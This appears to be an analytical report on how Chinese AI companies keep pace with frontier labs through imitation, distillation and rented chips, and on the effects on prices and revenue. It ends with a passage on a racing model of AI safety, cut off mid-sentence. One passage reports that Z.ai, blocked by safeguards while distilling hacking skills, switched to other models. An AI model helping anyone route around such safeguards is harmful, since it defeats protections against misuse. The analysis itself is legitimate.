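OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with open weights and a paper describing its training method. DeepSeek started with its existing base model, V3, gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. R1-Zero, the experimental version, learned from these rewards alone and developed long chains of reasoning that were often hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek trained the model on worked examples before this reinforcement learning.

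Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. For o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little additional computing power. At the rental prices used earlier, the computing would cost about $9 million for R1 and $88 million for o1. Neither amount includes experiments or salaries, and Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

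A follower has an easier task than an inventor because it knows that the goal can be reached. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one had. For example, in late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but described its design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 per cent on a test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90. The team may have used half as much computing power as DeepMind.

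Followers had more to gain than usual from copying reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A company could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, with post-training still at $2 million. The leaders got the same saving, but at first they did not use it to build much larger models. GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, and most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times as much as GPT-4. The computing power used to train the leaders' best models grew much more slowly than their budgets during that time, which made it easier for followers to catch up. Epoch AI expected this slow growth to end as post-training became a large expense.

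Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Epoch AI mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others move from poorer organisations to richer ones, above all from universities to the leading companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leading companies can therefore hire staff from followers more easily than followers can hire from them. The leaders may also be the fastest to copy new methods. According to a second-hand account reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement.

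Followers share more with each other. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the industry attribute China's progress to DeepSeek publishing a strong base model and other companies closing the remaining gap through post-training. A company that only post-trained DeepSeek's model would not count as a capable company here. But a company that trains its own model can still learn from DeepSeek's design and skip experiments DeepSeek has already run. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes open development as the organising principle of China's AI industry, but does not settle whether China prefers it or was forced into it by the chip shortage.

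Copying takes time as well. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research computing on experiments, so even with imitation they have to find things out for themselves. Economists have measured spillovers in other industries, though on a different scale. In one study, a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

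The calculation at the start assumes that followers have immediate access to new methods. If a follower got none of the past six months' improvements in algorithms, the extra efficiency it needs would rise from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 4.2. Imitation therefore keeps followers from falling further behind, but it does not explain how they make up the remaining factor of 2.5.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

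Distillation is the most promising explanation, since only a company with a weaker model can gain much from a competitor's stronger one. In the original technique, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. After "the cat sat on the", a teacher might give "mat" 60 per cent, "sofa" 25 and "floor" 10. The student learns that "sofa" would also have been a sensible choice, which it could not learn from the finished sentence. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so a student trained on it learns less from each example. When people accuse a company of distilling a competitor's model, they usually mean that it trained on this text.

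A company can use the stronger model at several stages of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, lists four uses:

- writing new problems and answers for the student to learn from
- producing step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate
- removing errors and duplicates from training data
- grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning

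Grading matters most on hard tasks. A simple program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether someone has translated a large program into another language without breaking anything.

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek itself, which had R1 write about 800,000 examples and used them to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the scores on AIME (a school mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

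| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion parameters, though it uses almost as many as R1 for each token. The 7-billion student kept 95 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 per cent on GPQA, which requires more factual knowledge. According to Epoch AI, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH.

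Distillation saves less computing power across a wide range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full models they come from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56 per cent of the time. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad abilities several times over.

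Training on another model's answers also takes little data. R1's 800,000 examples contained about 4 billion tokens. An exchange with a model may use 10,000 tokens, so 10 million exchanges would supply 100 billion, or 25 times as many. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $1.5 million. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) and found many small projects of this kind. By November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had turned about 5,000 of its answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive question could be used repeatedly.

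Distillation has limits for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Small student models lose much of their teacher's ability, as the table shows, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Students often do better on popular tests than on other work. A model also has to learn from its own successes and failures to reason well in many settings, so the follower still has to build practice tasks and pay for reinforcement learning. A leader can also prevent others from distilling its best model by not releasing it. The researchers in Shanghai warned that companies relying too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

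### The dispute over distillation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes what each company sought. DeepSeek targeted reasoning and used Claude to grade answers. Moonshot targeted programming, data analysis and the use of software tools. MiniMax also targeted programming and tools, and it moved nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named four more companies and gave much larger numbers.

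| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total |
| SenseTime | – | no total |

At 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, almost 400 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Not all of the exchanges would have become training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own, and saved some of the answers for training.

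None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, but others have disputed such accusations. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique that American companies and officials have recast as theft and a threat to national security. Chinese officials made a similar argument when they met American officials in Chengdu in July, though they said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that when members of the Trump administration accused Moonshot that month of building Kimi K3 on stolen material, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to K3's own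 innovations.

American companies disagree about distillation. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that urged politicians not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying. OpenAI signed it days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*. At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The two positions are compatible, since a company can defend the technique and still object when a competitor uses it without permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese open-weight models, which the makers permit.

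The most serious official accusation came in September, when three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, called distillation "the core" of the strategy of six Chinese developers, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). The agencies also claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The public could use Fable 5 for three days in June and then again from July 1, and K3 was among the highest-scoring models by mid-July. Data from Fable 5 could therefore have improved only the last weeks of K3's post-training, because Moonshot must have finished the main training run before then.

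Everyone who has estimated how much distillation helps has something to gain from the answer. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for stricter chip controls, and Nvidia wants to sell more chips. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges supports the view that these companies find distillation worthwhile, but it does not show how much worse their models would be without it.

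Neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may be why the leading companies have turned to politicians instead of the courts. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum describing deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In June the president told agencies in a memorandum to work with companies on protecting their models. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

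The companies have acted faster. Anthropic has improved the software that detects distillation, asks customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about distillation campaigns. But followers can switch to other models. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. In November, Moonshot was reportedly distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A follower can therefore keep distilling as long as it has access to one strong model. Withholding a model from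 the general public works better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, both of which it withheld in this way.

### Export controls, rented chips and Chinese chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the only factor here that clearly hurts the followers more than the leaders. At a summit at Tsinghua University, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated the American laboratories' advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese start-ups also have less money. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limited capital and export controls both contribute to their shortage of computing power.

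Chinese companies have eased the shortage by renting American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites insiders who say that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Anyone delivering American chips to a foreign data centre will need a licence if the centre provides companies from China and certain other countries with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s.

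Seven hundred and fifty chips are enough for experiments but not for a leading model. At 25 per cent utilisation, they would need almost a year to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026:

5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (750 × 10^15 × 0.25) ≈ 31 million seconds ≈ 358 days

A company could rent from several data centres at once, but training one model across distant sites is much harder than training it in a single building.

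The alternative is to use Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, American controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and buggy. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years and to accept higher costs when they cannot get them. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* covers six Chinese companies and finds that they still rely on Nvidia while trying out domestic chips.

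Meituan has gone further and trained LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware, as Gul points out. So a Chinese company can train a large, widely used model on domestic chips alone. It is much less certain that it can reach the frontier that way, partly because of the cost. If a Chinese chip does half as much work per dollar as an Nvidia chip, a tenfold gap in spending becomes a twentyfold gap in computing power. With the same 2.5-fold advantage, a follower's lag would grow from six months to nine.

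### Whether the savings add up

Epoch AI concluded in April that followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It expects their own inventions to help little, and imitation to help only slightly more because it benefits both sides. Distillation could shrink the gap severalfold but would probably not close it. Epoch AI thinks followers have kept pace mainly because the gap in computing power has not grown much, and that the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years. Some people in China are more pessimistic, including Tang Jie of Z.ai, who has said that the gap may be "actually widening".

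The verdict is about competing at the frontier itself. By the calculation above, a company that is six months behind needs a 2.5-fold advantage, and Epoch AI's own estimate of "several" times for distillation would cover that. So followers can fail to close a tenfold gap and still release models that are only months behind.

A good objection to Epoch AI's comparison is that MiniMax and Z.ai, which were included because their accounts are public, are not necessarily typical. Alibaba and ByteDance are far richer, and no comparable accounts exist for Moonshot, which has come closest to the leaders. If the nearest follower has a fifth of a leader's computing power instead of a tenth, a 2.5-fold advantage puts it three months behind, about where Moonshot was in early December. Lin's estimate counts against this objection, because he put the gap at tenfold or more while working for one of the rich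 companies.

Savings from different sources multiply. A company that gained a factor of 2 from distillation, 2 from its own methods and 2 from skipping experiments that others had published would gain a factor of 8 in total, almost enough to cancel a tenfold gap in computing power. Epoch AI treats the three sources one at a time and finds each too small. But multiplying them is valid only if the leaders do not get the same savings. The leaders can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers, so only the savings from distillation are hard for them to share.

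The followers' results since April do not refute Epoch AI's argument either. Moonshot trails by two to three months on a general index of public tests, but followers' lags have been closer to six months or more on private tests and long tasks, where distilled models tend to do worse.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that nobody outside the companies has the base model, the training data and the distilled examples, and that a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing scores can't replace this test, because the results have more than one explanation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science and are further behind on abstract puzzles, which could mean that they learned from American models or that their makers concentrated on the skills customers pay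 for. Researchers could at least run the experiment with smaller models, using an open-weight teacher, and measure how the benefit changes with the size of the student.

Recent restrictions also provide a rough test of how much the followers depend on American models and rented chips. In the autumn of 2026 American companies cut off some of the followers' access to their models, and in November the government restricted rented chips. According to insiders, Z.ai has moved its planned release of GLM-5.5 from November to the end of the year and may have to wait until 2027. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the time between its major models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until the middle of 2027.

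Losing distillation and losing computing power could lengthen the lag by similar amounts, so a longer lag would not by itself reveal the cause. If distillation supplied the whole 2.5-fold advantage and then stopped, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would fall from six months behind to ten. If distillation continued but the gap in computing power grew to thirtyfold, the same follower would be eleven months behind. A company that can no longer use distillation should fall behind mainly in programming and the use of tools, the skills it took from Claude, while one that has lost its chips should release fewer models and be weaker at everything. Meituan is a useful comparison because it trains on Chinese chips, so the rule on rented chips does not affect it. If its next model arrives on time while Moonshot's and Z.ai's are late, the shortage of chips is the more likely reason.

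## What followers cost the first movers in sales and prices

In the first quarter of 2026, when open-weight models were about four to six months behind closed ones, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its latest pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Leading companies' revenue has therefore both grown very fast and stayed flat while their lead was short. So far the leaders seem to have lost more business to one another than to the followers, although prices have started to fall.

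### The price of last season's model

When only one company offers a given level of ability, it can charge whatever that level is worth to its customers. Once a follower offers the same, each company can win customers by undercutting the other, as long as the price still covers the cost of running the model. Open weights speed up this price competition because anyone with chips can sell access to the model without having paid to train it.

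Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026. It costs $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. Suppose that an agent reads a million tokens of a company's code and writes 100,000. The job costs

1 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $15

On November 4 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about as well as Fable 5.1 on a general index. If it is as large as Kimi K3, it uses 104 billion parameters for each token. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so a million tokens take about 2 × 10^17 operations. At the chip speed and rent used earlier in this report, reading a million tokens would cost 46 cents at 25 per cent utilisation. Writing uses chips less efficiently, and a million written tokens would cost $2.31 at 5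 per cent utilisation.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $3 |
| Open-weight model at a fifth of Fable 5.1's price | $2 | $10 | $3 |
| Chips alone, for a model of Kimi K3's size | $0.46 | $2.31 | $0.69 |

Gizmochina reports the one-fifth ratio for Chinese models in general, so the fourth row is an illustration, not Moonshot's price list. The last row leaves out idle chips, staff and profit. Even so, a company that runs the model for others could charge $3 and still have plenty of room to lower its price.

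A customer should pay the extra $12 for Fable 5.1 only if it fails less often:

leader's highest price = follower's price + (leader's success rate − follower's success rate) × cost of a failure

If a failed job wastes $200 of a programmer's time, Fable 5.1 is worth $15 when its success rate is at least six percentage points higher than the open model's. If a failure wastes only $20, the gap must be at least 60 points. Once the follower's model succeeds just as often, the leader can charge no more than the follower's price of $3. After that, the leader earns a high margin only on newer models that can do what the follower's cannot.

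On the general index, that took Moonshot 64 days. But the market has grown so fast that Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace, took in about $11.8 billion in 64 days, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Some of that revenue came from older models, but a company can lose its exclusive position sooner than before and still earn more from it.

The leading companies also undercut their own prices. Anthropic sells Sonnet 5.5 at the same price as the illustrative open-weight model. OpenAI cut its prices sharply, and in August its GPT-5.6 Luna was the third most used model on OpenRouter, the marketplace for programmers. Some of the damage from followers should therefore appear as lower prices at the leading companies, even if no customer leaves.

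### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence on prices comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed before it listed on the stock market in November. The table uses figures from the prospectus as reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Sacra and Tully, 2026). Some of the first-quarter values come from subtracting one period's figure from another's.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
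|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Followers did not stop it from growing in the first half of 2026 or from making an operating profit in the second quarter.

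Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Kimi K3 came out. Nolan reports that Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue, compared with the second quarter, to cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts. With the same usage but without those reductions, revenue would have been 3.5 per cent higher. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, would have been about 18 per cent instead of 15, compared with 19 per cent in the second quarter. Lower prices probably increased usage, so the true cost to Anthropic was smaller.

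That is a small price cut by this industry's standards. Roodman estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, or nearly half each quarter. Anthropic would have had to cut its prices much further if its customers had been content with the performance available a few months earlier. Most of its revenue apparently comes from customers who keep moving to newer models or who have not looked for a cheaper supplier.

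Other explanations for the slowdown have little to do with followers. Anthropic blames its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing contracts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames the quality of its models, writing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that people disliked three successive versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion by the end of October.

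### OpenAI's two flat months

OpenAI ended November about 20 per cent below its own revenue target, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue growth between the second and third quarters had still been around 50 per cent. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders said customers had stopped increasing their spending.

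The Journal's sources at least partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released the model only in mid-November and revenue had been flat since the end of September. Forlini also points to Anthropic's strength among business customers and to Google's new Neon model, which is gaining users. But Neon came out in late November, and Amazon's first open-weight model, Ergo, in the first days of December, so neither can explain October's flat revenue.

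A shift from one leader to another fits the evidence better than competition from cheaper open-weight models, although the leaked figures cover only two months. Open-weight models could have contributed, as Kimi K3 had been available since July. But if they were the main cause, Anthropic should have suffered too, because it sells more to the businesses and programmers who use such models. Instead it added billions in annualised revenue that autumn.

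OpenAI has less room than Anthropic to absorb a price war. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion, and the adjusted figure presumably leaves out some costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, but it reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

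Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar, while OpenAI counts only its share of roughly 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. This difference caused confusion in September, when the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Epoch AI's database of AI companies now records $50 billion and explains that the higher figure came from investors who had tried to add the cloud partners' sales. By Anthropic's method, Anthropic's lead this autumn was closer to $80 billion against $70 billion than to $80 billion against $50 billion.

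### Who uses the followers' models

The followers look far stronger in usage figures than in revenue figures. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024. In 2025 they averaged 13 per cent and came close to 30 per cent in some weeks, according to OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, as reported in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026, and by July they handled more than four times as many tokens (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). By then they accounted for about 60 per cent of the tokens that American companies used on the site, up from less than 10 per cent a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

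Xiaomi's rise was the most sudden. Its MiMo-V2-Pro was the most used model on OpenRouter in March, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. The marketing firm Digital Applied puts Xiaomi's April usage there at 4.21 trillion tokens a week, or 21.1 per cent of the total, compared with 7.5 per cent for OpenAI. It adds that the most popular Chinese models were not among the ten most capable.

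OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market, however. Xiaomi's figures imply that it handles about 20 trillion tokens a week in total. Cloutier and colleagues report numbers that imply OpenAI's own service for programmers handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March. OpenAI's traffic on OpenRouter, some 1.5 trillion tokens a week, was only about 1 per cent of what it sold directly to programmers, and those direct sales don't include ChatGPT. People use OpenRouter to switch between models and compare prices, whereas a large company with a contract buys from the developer or its usual cloud provider.

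Token counts don't measure revenue, either. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, a year of all OpenRouter traffic at April's level would be worth about $1 billion, and Xiaomi's share about $220 million. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then at least $30 billion.

Reports that famous companies have switched also need careful reading. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", but Airbnb later told CNBC that it mainly used American models and made "limited" use of Chinese ones. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that an American start-up with open-weight models in its product has an 80 per cent chance of using Chinese ones, a figure that leaves out start-ups using only closed models.

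Even so, open-weight models now have a large market outside OpenRouter. Fireworks, an American company that runs them for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for programmers five months earlier. That volume would be worth almost $15 billion a year at $1 per million tokens, but only $1.5 billion at 10 cents. Fireworks' revenue would therefore be a much better guide to the leaders' losses than its token count.

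Many users of open-weight models pay the makers nothing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts more than 100,000 models built from Alibaba's Qwen. Each may replace some purchases from a leading company without bringing Alibaba any income. A follower's model can therefore reduce the leaders' sales by much more than the follower earns, and comparing the revenue of Chinese and American companies understates this effect.

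### What keeps customers from switching

The formula for the leader's highest price assumes that customers know which models are equally good and can change supplier for free, but neither assumption is quite true. SemiAnalysis' staff preferred Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3 partly because they liked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The investment research firm PitchBook argues in *Anthropic* (2026) that Claude Code protects the company better than test scores do, because businesses have built it into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook writes that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while the cost of switching remains.

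Anthropic's net revenue retention seems to support this, though it measures growth in spending more than loyalty. It was about 900 per cent in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much in total. Retention would also be 900 per cent if ten customers spent $1 each, then five left and the other five increased their spending to $18 each.

Other evidence suggests that customers do switch providers. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model. Forbes reported in November that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, had moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it can now serve some requests with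 a model it controls instead of paying a leading company for all of them.

Big buyers have the most to gain from such a change. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about $8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue. A buyer of that size can pay its own engineers to adapt an open-weight model, or use the threat of doing so to bargain for a discount. Smaller customers are also starting to look at their bills. A consultant told Axios that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

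Many American and European buyers still trust American companies more than Chinese ones, but hosting firms can remove part of this obstacle. Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on machines in the United States and promises not to keep customers' data. This addresses the worry about sending secrets to China, but not the worry about what a Chinese company may have trained the model to do. The leaders can also lose trust. Spellbook's case suggests this can happen when a supplier enters its customer's market, and Mowshowitz mentions the rules on keeping users' data that came with Fable as another cause. Those rules also limit the commercial advantage of having users' data, since collecting more of it may drive customers away.

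Consumers are probably harder to win over than businesses. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and Google's Gemini app had a billion monthly users. Someone who pays a fixed $20 a month, or nothing, does not see token prices and has little reason to look for a cheaper model. Google can also build Gemini into its search engine and into Android phones. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has no comparable way to reach users in most Western countries.

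Reserved computing power protects a leader only while demand is strong. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI presented itself to frustrated programmers as the steadier supplier when Anthropic ran short of chips in the spring. A company with spare chips could have kept that business. But Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, much of it without any long-term commitment. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue but owed $69.8 billion within twelve months under its purchase agreements and leases. If followers drove prices down, customers could leave or pay less at once, while most of Anthropic's bills would stay the same.

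Of these protections, the products built around a model look strongest for business customers, and habit looks strongest for consumers. Neither has stopped customers from moving between leading companies that offer similar products. Followers may attract these customers more easily once they sell good products of their own, or once firms like Cursor build such products on open-weight models.

### How erosion would appear in the accounts

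The first figure to watch is the revenue Anthropic loses to price cuts, which equalled about 3.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. With an adjusted margin of 15 per cent, a 15 per cent fall in average prices would eliminate its adjusted profit if usage and costs stayed the same. Larger price cuts alone would not prove that followers are gaining, because cheaper computing also lets a company lower prices while keeping its margin.

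Revenue per dollar of computing helps to separate the two. Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity, which should raise the figure above the third quarter's $1.72. If it falls instead, and Anthropic has not greatly increased its spending on research, lower prices are the most likely reason. Price cuts on individual models would be an earlier sign. A leader that cuts the price of its best model within weeks of a follower matching it, before the leader has a better one to sell, is probably responding to the follower.

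If OpenAI's revenue stays near $50 billion while Anthropic and Google keep growing, customers are choosing other leaders over OpenAI. But if growth slows at all three while businesses use more AI than ever and firms like Fireworks earn much more, the followers are taking the business. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027, and its prospectus should make it easier to tell which is happening by giving audited revenue, the amount lost to price cuts and the share of sales that comes through partners.

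## Whether many capable companies are safer than a few

Competition that forces AI companies to cut prices may also tempt them to cut back on safety, because testing a model and fixing its faults take time and computing power that could go into the next model. People who worry about accidents and misuse therefore often prefer a few companies with a comfortable lead. Others worry more about a company that nobody can restrain, and would rather have many companies of similar strength.

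### When care slows a team down

The case against having many developers has a simple mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a level of care between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so

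score = skill − care

The team with the highest score finishes first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of care, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, who did not want Google to develop advanced AI alone, would have had a fairly high e.

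Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the best team has a lead of Δ over the second and takes care s. To win, the second team would have to cut its own care to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. Cutting care therefore pays only if

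s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ ÷ e

The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to gamble:

leader's care = lead ÷ enmity (at most 1)

With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a care level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to zero. Adding teams raises the risk because it shrinks the lead. With n teams, the best team's average lead over the second is µ ÷ (n + 1), which is a third of µ for two teams and a sixth for five.

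If the teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, they all choose the same care and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting care by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which it does once in n races. The gain and the loss balance when

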